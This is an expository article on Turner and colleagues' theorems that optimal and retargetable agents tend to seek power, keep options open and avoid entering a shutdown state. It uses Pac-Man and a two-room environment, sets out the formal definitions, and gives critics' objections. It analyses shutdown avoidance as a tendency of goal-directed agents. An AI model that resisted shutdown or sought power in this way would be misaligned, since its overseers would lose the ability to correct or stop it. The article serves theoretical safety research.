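# Symmetry and retargetability arguments that most goals favour seeking power

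## The claim and the decision problem behind it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive, gathering resources or keeping options open. In a series of papers that began in 2019, Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, and several co-authors turned part of this idea into theorems. Roughly, they proved that for any starting goal, most ways of reshuffling which outcomes it rewards favour keeping options open over closing them off. The reasoning relies on a symmetry between outcomes, which a video game with three endings can illustrate.

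Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a ghost to his left. If he goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he escapes and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use this position in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, but ignore the game's usual score. They suppose that the agent assigns a utility of 10 to one ending, 5 to another and 0 to the third, and pursues the ending with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the three utilities.

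| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right |

Four of the six assignments make survival optimal, because the 10 falls equally often on each ending and two of the three endings need Pac-Man alive. Turner and Tadepalli show this by swapping numbers, which is less direct here but also works in harder cases. In the first row, dying is best. Swapping the numbers on death and the cherry gives the third row, and swapping those on death and the apple gives the sixth. The same swaps turn the second row into the fourth and fifth. So every assignment that favours dying has two partners that favour living, and no two assignments that favour dying share a partner. The argument works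 for any three different numbers.

An agent with the goal in the first row still correctly goes left. The count is lopsided because one move in the maze leads to a single ending, while the other keeps two available.

### Bostrom's thesis

The best-known statement of the informal claim is in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom holds that some things raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named this the instrumental convergence thesis. His first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

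Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this statement contains two claims. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will actually pursue those things. Thorstad, a critic of the thesis, thinks the second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help him with a great deal, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it.

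The Pac-Man argument assumes that the agent does whatever is best by its goal. The agent has one complete ranking of endings, which already accounts for any scruples, and picks the top one. How closely real systems resemble such an agent is a separate question.

Some researchers expected highly capable agents to seek power, while others replied that this fear projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set psychology aside and ask what the best course of action in a given environment usually looks like across many goals. Turner said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the power-seeking thesis could have turned out false, and that it is false under some narrow conditions. He had come to the question because he could not explain why, in his earlier work, penalising an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly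 generated goals also kept it from causing unwanted side effects.

### The decision problem

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). At each step, the world is in one state from a finite set $S$, and the agent takes one action from a finite set $A$. The transition function $T(s,a)$ gives a probability distribution over next states, which depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$. A terminal state $s$ is one that the agent can never leave, so $T(s,a)$ puts probability 1 on $s$ for every action $a$. Death is a terminal state in Pac-Man, and models of robots often represent shutdown as one too.

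A policy $\pi$ is a rule that names an action for each state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, which the agent collects every time it is there. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Starting from state $s$, and writing $s_t$ for the state after $t$ steps, a policy has the value

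$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big].$$

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value it achieves. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and vary only $R$, which represents the goal.

The discount rate can decide which move is optimal. Suppose that the escape route takes Pac-Man one extra step, that being dead earns 10 per step and being at the cherry 12, and that everything else earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.5$, going left is worth 10 and going right 6. With $\gamma=0.9$, going left is worth 90 and going right 97.2, so the same reward function now makes survival optimal. The six-row table ignores delays because it compares only where Pac-Man ends up. That is the right comparison for an average-optimal agent, which maximises average reward per time step over an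 unlimited future. Turner and colleagues prove their own result about Pac-Man for such agents.

### Measuring power

Power, on their account, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Since $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ measures how well an agent at $s$ can do by the goal $R$, averaging it over many goals should give a measure of power. This needs a distribution $D$ over reward functions to average with, and two repairs. The value includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, so they subtract it. The value also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so they divide by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the combined weight of all future steps. They write the result in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word:

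$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads on average to states with at least as much of it.

Two cases are easy to compute. Let the reward of every state be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead Pac-Man collects $R(\text{death})$ at every future step whatever he does. The bracket then equals $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R(\text{death})$, the factor in front cancels the fraction, and the POWER of death is the mean of one uniform draw, which is 1/2. Now put him at a fork with the cherry and the apple each one step away. He goes to whichever has the higher reward and stays there, so the POWER of the fork is the expected maximum of two draws. Both draws fall below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger one has density $2x$ and mean

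$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With a free choice of $k$ endings the figure is $k/(k+1)$, and each further option adds less than the one before.

An option is worth less if the agent cannot keep it. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state, but cannot remain at the neighbour. The first state's POWER is $(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2})/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises and the agent gives more weight to the long run.

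The other quantity they use is optimality probability, the chance that some optimal policy takes a given action when nature draws the goal from $D$:

$$P_D(s,a,\gamma)=\Pr_{R\sim D}\big(\text{some policy optimal for } R \text{ at } \gamma \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s\big).$$

If Pac-Man maximises average reward and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, going left is optimal with probability 1/3 and going right with probability 2/3. This is because left leads to death, right leads to two other outcomes, and each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward.

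The two measures can rank moves differently. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet with uniform rewards the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3. On AXRP, Turner illustrates how this can happen with someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who can spend a step on an upgrade that adds the missing spot. The upgrade increases what they can do, but for almost every destination it wastes a step. So "optimal policies seek power" is not true by definition, even when power is defined in terms of optimal value.

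### Why reshuffle the goals

The values of both formulas depend heavily on the distribution $D$ in their subscripts. Suppose $D$ puts all its weight on a single reward function, which gives 1 for being dead and 0 for everything else. Then death has POWER 1, the highest value possible, the fork between cherry and apple has POWER 0, and going left has an optimality probability of 1. Similarly, if a distribution rewards a robot only for being in the shutdown state, that state has the greatest POWER. Any claim that being switched off leaves an agent with less power than staying on therefore has to specify the distribution.

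One response is to choose a distribution and defend it. The uniform, independent distribution above arguably represents ignorance, but a weaker assumption is often enough. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) requires only that any assignment of utilities be exactly as likely as each of its reshufflings, that the distribution rule out no region of possible utility functions, and that total indifference have probability zero. The death-only distribution violates the first condition because it gives no chance to the matching goal that rewards only the cherry. These conditions are still an assumption about which goals are likely, and someone who expects designers to aim for particular goals has no reason to accept it.

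Turner and colleagues' alternative is to start from any distribution at all, including one that contains a single goal, and look at everything that reshuffling can turn it into. A permutation $\phi$ is a relabelling of the states, and applying it to a reward function moves the rewards along with the labels, so that the reward once attached to $s$ now belongs to $\phi(s)$:

$$(\phi\cdot R)(\phi(s))=R(s).$$

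The orbit of $R$ is the set of every version of $R$ that permuting the states produces, $\{\phi\cdot R : \phi \text{ a permutation of } S\}$. If we treat the three endings as the only states, the six rows of the Pac-Man table are one orbit. A goal that gives several states the same reward has a smaller orbit, because swapping those states leaves it unchanged.

Permutations also act on distributions. If a reward function is drawn from $D$ and permuted by $\phi$, the result has distribution $\phi\cdot D$. If the expected reward under $D$ is high at the cherry and low at the apple, the reverse is true for one member of its orbit.

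The distribution that rewards only death has an orbit of three members over the three endings, which reward only death, only the cherry and only the apple. Death has greater POWER than the fork under the first, and the fork has greater POWER under the other two. The first is still an exception, but it is outnumbered within its own orbit. By the theorems, if the environment has the right symmetry, every orbit has at least as many members that strictly favour the larger set of options as members that strictly favour the smaller. This is roughly what "most" means in the theorems.

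The method also gives the first approach's result. When rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, reshuffling them among states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. A claim about most of the orbit is then an inequality about that single distribution.

### What a complete argument needs

With only three endings, one can check everything by eye. In a larger environment, one must first find the symmetry by showing that the choice that keeps options open offers a relabelled copy of whatever the other choice offers. One must then count the endings and work out the size of the majority, including whether a choice with a thousand times as many endings wins by a thousand to one. The swapping argument also needs checking for agents that don't maximise, such as satisficers, which settle for whatever is good enough, and Boltzmann-rational agents, which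 merely choose better options more often than worse ones.

The count also depends on which outcomes and goals are included. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner what happens if Pac-Man shows the same bare game-over screen however the game ends. Turner agreed that if this is the only final state, average-optimal policies need not tend to stay alive. It is also unclear which reshuffled goals belong in the count, since nobody would ever write some of them down. Finally, four rows out of six amount to a two-thirds chance only if the rows are equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

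It is more doubtful whether any of this describes trained systems. In May 2023 Turner added a note to his earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, writing that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it relied on an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The argument therefore needs an account of how rewards shape a trained agent's behaviour, and a comparison with how AI models behave in tests. It also needs to connect an agent's own options to its effect on other people. Pac-Man, for example, takes nothing from anyone by going right, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

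## Showing that one choice offers a copy of another's options

Pac-Man's choice was easy to analyse because each move led to a short list of endings. In most environments the agent keeps moving, and each choice leads to many possible futures that differ in which states the agent visits and when. Showing that one choice offers a relabelled copy of another's options first requires writing these futures in a form that allows relabelling.

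### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe a future by how much time the agent spends in each state. Let $\mathbf e_s$ be the vector with a 1 in the entry for state $s$ and 0 everywhere else. The visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ that starts from $s$ is

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}].$$

Each entry of the visit distribution $\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$ counts the agent's visits to one state under policy $\pi$ starting from $s$, with a visit $t$ steps ahead counting for $\gamma^t$. The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so changing the policy only shifts weight between states. With the reward function written as a vector $R$ with one entry per state, the policy's value is $\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^\top R$. The environment determines which visit distributions are available, and the goal enters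 only through $R$. The agent's option set at $s$ is the set $\mathcal F(s)$ of all visit distributions that policies can produce from $s$.

The running example in the 2021 version of the paper has eight states. From the start, $\star$, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state $\varnothing$ that it can never leave. The right room has an entrance $r_0$, from which the agent steps to $r_1$ or $r_2$. It can then stay where it is or move between $r_1$ and $r_2$. The left room has the same layout, with states $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, except that the agent cannot stay at $\ell_2$ and must return to $\ell_1$. Once inside a room, the agent cannot get back to the start.

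At $\ell_1$ the agent can stay for good or alternate between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$:

$$\mathcal F(\ell_1)=\Big\{\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{\ell_1},\ \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma^2}(\mathbf e_{\ell_1}+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{\ell_2})\Big\}.$$

At $r_1$ it can do the equivalent of both, and it can also cross to $r_2$ and stay there:

$$\mathcal F(r_1)=\Big\{\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{r_1},\ \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma^2}(\mathbf e_{r_1}+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{r_2}),\ \mathbf e_{r_1}+\tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{r_2}\Big\}.$$

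At $\varnothing$ there is only $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_\varnothing$.

An option is dominated if no reward function, at any discount rate, makes it strictly better than every other option at that state. Alternating between $r_1$ and $r_2$ is dominated. Its visit distribution is a weighted average of the other two in $\mathcal F(r_1)$, so its value cannot exceed the better of those two. The weights are $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ on staying at $r_1$ and $1/(1+\gamma)$ on crossing and staying. Alternating in the left room is not dominated, because it is the only way to visit $\ell_2$ from $\ell_1$. Turner and colleagues write $\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s)$ for the non-dominated options at $s$.

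### The swap that makes the copy

Now swap $\ell_0$ with $r_0$, $\ell_1$ with $r_1$ and $\ell_2$ with $r_2$, and leave $\star$ and $\varnothing$ alone. Call this permutation $\phi$. It turns the options at $\ell_1$ into

$$\phi\cdot\mathcal F(\ell_1)=\Big\{\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{r_1},\ \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma^2}(\mathbf e_{r_1}+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{r_2})\Big\}\subsetneq\mathcal F(r_1).$$

So $r_1$ offers a copy of every option that $\ell_1$ offers, plus one more. In general, an option set $A$ contains a copy of an option set $B$ if some involution (a permutation that only swaps pairs) maps $B$ to a subset of $A$.

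Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 at $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and 0 elsewhere. An agent at $\ell_1$ can then achieve a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent at $r_1$ gets 0. After $\phi$ moves the rewards, these values are swapped. For other rewards the values may not swap exactly, but if $\ell_1$ was strictly better before the swap, $r_1$ is strictly better after it. An agent at $r_1$ can now get at least the value $\ell_1$ had before, because the right room has the left room's old rewards and a copy of its options. An agent at $\ell_1$ can get at most the value $r_1$ had before, because the left room has the right room's old rewards but no options that the right room lacks.

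The definition requires an involution because of the second half of that reasoning. If a permutation sent $\ell_1$'s reward to $r_1$ but gave $\ell_1$ the reward of some third state, the left room might become more valuable than before.

### Comparisons at any discount rate

The sign $\geq_{\text{most}}$ between two quantities means that, in every orbit of distributions, the first is strictly larger at least as often as the second is. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the set of distributions considered must be closed under permutation, so that it contains the whole orbit of each member.

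Proposition 6.6 compares states. If $\mathcal F(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s')$, then for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1,

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ \text{POWER}_D(s',\gamma),$$

where $D$ ranges over distributions with bounded rewards, so that the averages exist. Only the non-dominated options at $s'$ need a copy, since the others never raise the optimal value there. If $\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s)$ also has a member outside the copy of $\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s')$, the reverse relation fails whenever $0<\gamma<1$.

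The proposition ranks $r_1$ above $\ell_1$ because $r_1$ has an extra option, which is to cross to $r_2$ and stay there. It also ranks both states above $\varnothing$, because swapping $\varnothing$ with either one turns the option of staying shut down into the option of staying in that state. Individual orbits can still tie. For example, of the eight goals that reward a single state, two give $\ell_1$ more POWER than $r_1$, two give $\ell_1$ less, and four give neither state any. Turner and colleagues also warn against combining these results into a single ranking. The goals that give $\ell_1$ more POWER than $\varnothing$ need not be the ones that give $r_1$ more than $\ell_1$, so it does not follow that most goals put all three states in that order.

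Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, at a state $s$. Let $F_a$ be the part of $\mathcal F(s)$ that comes from policies taking $a$ at $s$, and define $F_{a'}$ likewise for $a'$. If $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$ and the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then the expected POWER of the next state under $a$ is $\geq_{\text{most}}$ the expected POWER under $a'$, again for bounded rewards. The proof needs the no-return condition because a policy assigns one action to each state. If the agent could return to $s$, a policy that took $a'$ there would have to take it again on each return, so $F_{a'}$ would leave out some of the options available after $a'$.

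For optimality the condition is different. The states that can follow $a$ or $a'$ must be out of reach from $s$ unless the agent takes $a$, $a'$ or an action with the same transition probabilities as one of them. Then

$$P_D(s,a,\gamma)\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ P_D(s,a',\gamma)$$

for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 and every distribution $D$, bounded or not. In both cases the reverse relation fails for $0<\gamma<1$ if $F_a$ has a member that lies outside the copy and is non-dominated at $s$.

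In the two-room environment, going left from $\star$ allows four different futures and going right allows six. The swap $\phi$ carries the four into the six and leaves two over:

$$\mathbf e_\star+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{r_0}+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{r_2}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf e_\star+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{r_0}+\gamma^2\mathbf e_{r_1}+\tfrac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{r_2}.$$

The first goes straight to $r_2$ and stays, which is the unique best plan for a goal that rewards only $r_2$. The second stops at $r_1$ on the way and is dominated. Neither room has another door or leads back to $\star$, so both conditions hold. At every discount rate, going right tends to be optimal and tends to seek POWER compared with going left.

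The condition about other routes is easy to overlook, but the argument can fail without it. Suppose action $a$ leads through a corridor $w$ to a final state $x$, and action $a'$ leads through a corridor $v$ to a final state $y$. The two option sets are copies of each other. Now add a third action, a shortcut straight to $x$, and consider goals that each reward a single state. Rewarding $v$ or $y$ makes $a'$ optimal and $a$ not. Only rewarding $w$ does the opposite, because an agent rewarded at $x$ takes the shortcut. Two of these goals therefore favour $a'$ and only one favours $a$, although $F_a$ still contains a copy of $F_{a'}$.

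### Why shutdown needs a different result

Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the comparison between going left and shutting down. An agent that shuts down is in its permanent state after one step, while an agent that goes left must first spend a step at the entrance $\ell_0$. No relabelling removes that step, so going left does not offer a copy of the option of shutting down. Thorstad, who sets out the same environment, nevertheless concludes that going left is $\geq_{\text{most}}$ shutting down in optimality probability at every discount rate.

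The conclusion is also false. Consider the eight goals that give 0 to one state and 1 to each of the others. If the 0 is on $\ell_0$ or $\ell_1$, shutting down is optimal and going left is not, because an agent in the left room has to pass through $\ell_0$ and cannot keep away from $\ell_1$. If the 0 is on $\varnothing$, going left is optimal and shutting down is not. For the other five goals, both are optimal. So for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is better than going left for two goals in this orbit and worse for only one. Thorstad's matching claim about POWER is true, because POWER leaves out the reward of the agent's current state, so the reward at the entrance, $\ell_0$, doesn't affect the comparison.

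### Comparisons in the long run

Visit distributions record timing, so one extra step in a corridor can spoil a copy. For agents that care only about the long run, Turner and colleagues discard the timing and use recurrent state distributions:

$$\text{RSD}(s)=\Big\{\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\ :\ \pi\text{ a policy}\Big\}.$$

Each gives the share of its time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, and its entries add up to 1. From $\star$ there are six:

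$$\mathbf e_\varnothing,\quad \mathbf e_{\ell_1},\quad \tfrac12(\mathbf e_{\ell_1}+\mathbf e_{\ell_2}),\quad \mathbf e_{r_1},\quad \mathbf e_{r_2},\quad \tfrac12(\mathbf e_{r_1}+\mathbf e_{r_2}).$$

The start and the entrances no longer appear. Only the last of the six is dominated, so $\text{RSD}_{\text{nd}}(\star)$ is the set of the other five. A policy is average-optimal if, from every state, it settles into a recurrent distribution with the highest average reward available.

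Theorem 6.13 does for these long-run outcomes what Proposition 6.9 does for actions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be subsets of $\text{RSD}(s)$, and let $Y$ contain a copy of $X$. Suppose also that no member of $X$ or $Y$ shares a state with any member of $\text{RSD}_{\text{nd}}(s)$ outside them. (In the paper's terms, the vectors are orthogonal.) Then

$$P_D(Y,\text{average})\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ P_D(X,\text{average})$$

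for every distribution $D$, where $P_D(Y,\text{average})$ is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in $Y$. The reverse relation fails if $Y$ has a non-dominated member outside the copy. The requirement about shared states plays the same part as the requirement about other routes in Proposition 6.9, since it allows a swap that moves rewards between $X$ and $Y$ without changing the value of anything else.

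For the two rooms, let $Y$ be the right room's three recurrent distributions and $X$ the left room's two. The swap $\phi$ gives a copy of $X$ inside $Y$, with $\mathbf e_{r_2}$ left over, and $\mathbf e_\varnothing$ shares no state with either room. With average reward, one can compare the left room with shutdown by swapping $\varnothing$ and $\ell_1$, and the left room ranks at least as high in every orbit. The eight goals with a single 0 show that this ranking can fail at every discount rate below 1. Turner and colleagues leave the link between average reward and discount rates near 1 to future work. They do establish such a link for POWER, which varies continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma=1$ also does so at discount rates close enough to 1.

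Turner and colleagues expect the theorem to cover many standard test environments because these tend to have regular spatial layouts. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its position can be described by a room number and a place in that room, and its long-run outcomes fall into three matching sets, one for each room.

### Avoiding any single resting place

A state where the agent can stay by repeating some action is a 1-cycle. The states $\varnothing$, $\ell_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are all 1-cycles, but only $\varnothing$ is terminal. Corollary 6.14 needs only two of them. If $\mathbf e_x$ and $\mathbf e_{s'}$ are different members of $\text{RSD}(s)$, then

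$$P_D(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average})\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ P_D(\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average}),$$

and if there is a third 1-cycle in $\text{RSD}(s)$, the reverse relation fails. To get this from the theorem, let $X$ contain only $\mathbf e_x$, let $Y$ contain everything else, and swap $x$ with $s'$. Nothing lies outside $X$ and $Y$, so the condition about shared states holds automatically. This is why the corollary is so much easier to apply than the other results. Nobody has to find a matching room, or even to know what the rest of the environment looks like.

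By the corollary, average-optimal agents tend to end up somewhere other than the shutdown state $\varnothing$. An agent that enters $\varnothing$ can never leave, so these agents must tend not to enter it. The same reasoning applies to the full Pac-Man game, where moving into the ghost leads to one final screen and the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes.

The extra step depends on shutdown being terminal. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room has a 1-cycle there, and the corollary implies that it tends not to idle there forever. It may still cross the spot or wait there for a while before moving on, just as an agent in the right room may pass through $r_1$ before settling at $r_2$.

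The corollary applies equally to shutdown, to $r_1$ and to the ending in which Pac-Man gets the cherry, because it compares any single resting place with all the others combined. It therefore does not show that shutdown is especially unattractive. The conclusion also depends on modelling shutdown as one state. Thorstad objects that a designer could reverse the result by replacing that state with a large network of harmless ones.

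Corollary 6.14 also guarantees only that no orbit contains more objective functions that favour shutdown than favour avoiding it. This is weaker than the claim in the introduction to Turner's dissertation, where he writes that the "vast majority" of objective functions score plans that avoid shutdown more highly. Guaranteeing a larger majority requires several copies of the other choice's options at once. Turner and Tadepalli use this approach to raise the share to at least three-quarters of every orbit in a similar small environment.

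### When the copy is not exact

All of these results allow for randomness in the environment, but the copy has to reproduce the probabilities exactly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make this hard, and they leave sets that are "almost similar" for future work.

A small chance of slipping can break the copy. Suppose that whenever the agent tries to stay at $r_1$ or $r_2$, it slips to the other with probability 1%, while the left room works as before. The agent can now come closest to staying at $r_1$ by stepping back each time it slips, which puts it there about 99.0% of the time and at $r_2$ for the rest. The left room still offers $\mathbf e_{\ell_1}$, with all of the agent's time in one state, and nothing in the right room matches it, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies. If the agent slipped in the same way in the left room, the copy would be exact again.

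The majority can also reverse, as it does for the eight goals with a single 0 when the agent maximises average reward. On a dry floor, a 0 on $\ell_1$ makes only the right room optimal, and both rooms do equally well for the other seven goals, so the right room is better for one goal and the left room for none. On the slippery floor, an agent in the right room cannot entirely avoid either $r_1$ or $r_2$, so a 0 on either makes only the left room optimal. The left room is then better for two goals and the right room for one.

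Any chance of slipping causes this reversal, although with a 1% chance the agent that goes right loses only about 1% of its average reward. The reversal comes entirely from goals that were indifferent between the rooms, because if a goal makes one room strictly better, that room stays better when the chance of slipping is small enough. A theorem about near-copies would therefore have to exclude near-ties, or count a choice as favoured only if it wins by some margin.

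### More POWER, but less often optimal

In Proposition 6.9, the choice that tends to seek POWER also tends to be optimal, but this is not true in general. In the earlier example from an appendix to the 2021 paper, with $\gamma=1$, going north leads to more POWER than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with probability only 1/3.

The following layout gives these figures. North leads to a state $A$, where the agent can stay or move to $B$. North-east leads directly to $B$, where the agent can stay or move to $C$, a terminal state. From $A$ the agent can settle in any of the three states, so the POWER of $A$ is the expected maximum of three uniform draws, 3/4. From $B$ it can settle in two of them, which gives 2/3. But going north is better only if $A$ has the highest reward of the three, which has probability 1/3. If $B$ or $C$ has the highest reward, the agent can reach it either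 way, and going north makes it spend a step at a worse state.

When $A$ is best, which happens a third of the time, going north raises the agent's long-run average reward by 1/4 in expectation. This accounts for the whole 1/12 difference in POWER. In the other two-thirds of cases, going north loses a single step's reward, which has no effect on a long-run average. POWER averages the size of the gains, so an occasional large gain outweighs frequent tiny losses, while optimality probability only counts how often each move is optimal. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median.

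The disagreement depends on what $\gamma=1$ means. Here it stands for the limit of optimal behaviour as the discount rate approaches 1, where losing one step still affects which moves are optimal. The lost step would not matter to a strictly average-optimal agent, for which going north would always be among the optimal moves.

The problem remains when the rewards are reshuffled. Every long-run outcome worth having from $B$ is also available from $A$, so $A$ has at least as much POWER under every distribution. But the independent uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, and under it going north-east is optimal more often. So a move can tend to seek POWER without tending to be optimal.

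This layout also shows why the definition of a copy requires an involution. Relabelling $B$ as $A$, $C$ as $B$ and $A$ as $C$ turns staying at $B$ into staying at $A$, and passing through $B$ to settle at $C$ into passing through $A$ to settle at $B$. An agent that goes north can do both, so north offers a relabelled version of everything north-east offers. But this relabelling moves three states in a cycle. An involution can only swap states in pairs, and no set of such swaps turns north-east's options into ones that north offers. If the definition allowed any permutation, Proposition 6.9 would wrongly imply that north is favoured.

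The two measures do agree when two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to be average-optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think such cases are fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

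## Counting how many reshuffled goals favour the larger set

The theorems turn the swapping argument into a claim about "most" goals by counting within each orbit.

Turner and colleagues define "most" for two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that each assign a number to every distribution over reward functions. The POWER of two different states is one example. They write $f_1(D)\geq_{\text{most}}f_2(D)$ when every distribution $D$ under consideration satisfies

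$$\big|\{D'\in\text{orbit}(D): f_1(D')>f_2(D')\}\big|\ \geq\ \big|\{D'\in\text{orbit}(D): f_1(D')<f_2(D')\}\big|.$$

They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit counts as one vote for whichever function is larger, and ties count as abstentions. The relation holds if $f_1$ wins or draws in every orbit, so it holds in both directions when every orbit is a draw. The theorems about copies therefore add a condition under which the reverse relation fails, meaning $f_1$ wins outright in at least one orbit.

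Turner and Tadepalli generalise the definition. Instead of a distribution over reward functions, they allow any targeting parameter $\theta$, meaning whatever input steers a decision rule. They write $f(X\mid\theta)$ for a score, typically the probability that the rule picks something from the option set $X$. They also add a factor $n$. For two option sets $A$ and $B$, let $W(\theta)$ be the members of $\theta$'s orbit that give $B$ the higher score, and $L(\theta)$ those that give $A$ the higher score. Then

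$$f(B\mid\theta)\ \geq^{n}_{\text{most}}\ f(A\mid\theta)\quad\text{means}\quad |W(\theta)|\geq n\,|L(\theta)|\ \text{ for every }\theta.$$

With $n=1$ this is the original relation.

### Why the larger set cannot lose

Suppose that $B$ contains a copy of $A$, meaning that $\phi\cdot A\subseteq B$ for some involution $\phi$. The proof needs $f$ to meet two conditions. Relabelling the options and the goal together must leave the score $f$ unchanged, so that $f(\phi\cdot X\mid\phi\cdot\theta)=f(X\mid\theta)$, and adding options to $X$ must never lower its score. If $f$ is the probability that the agent chooses an option from $X$, the second condition always holds. The first also requires that $\phi$ leave the agent's full menu of options unchanged, or at least the part that can affect the choice.

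Now take any $\theta$ in $L$, so that $A$ scores higher than $B$. Then

$$f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)=f(\phi\cdot A\mid\theta)\leq f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)=f(\phi\cdot A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)\leq f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

We get the first equality by relabelling both the options and the goal, using the fact that applying $\phi$ twice restores $\theta$. Both weak inequalities hold because $\phi\cdot A$ lies inside $B$. The strict inequality is the assumption about $\theta$. Therefore $B$ scores higher than $A$ under $\phi\cdot\theta$, so $\phi$ sends every member of $L$ to a member of $W$.

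It also never sends two different goals to the same goal, because applying $\phi$ twice returns the original goal. So $W$ has at least as many members as $L$ in every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. The final counting step works for any such permutation, because a permutation never sends two different goals to the same goal. The involution matters only in the earlier step of showing that the rule is retargetable.

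### Several copies at once

In 2021 Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable involutions guarantees a stronger tendency than an environment with one. They also conjectured that a choice with 500 times as many options is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as it is worse for. Turner and Tadepalli proved this, taking "500 times as many options" to mean that the larger set contains 500 copies of the smaller one.

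Giving each member of $L$ one partner in $W$ for each of $n$ involutions doesn't prove that $W$ is $n$ times as large, because the partners can overlap. Turner and Tadepalli give an artificial rule for Pac-Man's three endings that produces such an overlap. The utilities are 1, 2 and 3, and the rule favours death for exactly the three assignments in the first column below, each of which lists the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple in that order.

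| Favours death | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Every assignment that favours death has two partners that favour living, but the six entries on the right contain only three different assignments, each appearing twice. Three assignments therefore favour death and three favour living, so living does not have a two-to-one majority.

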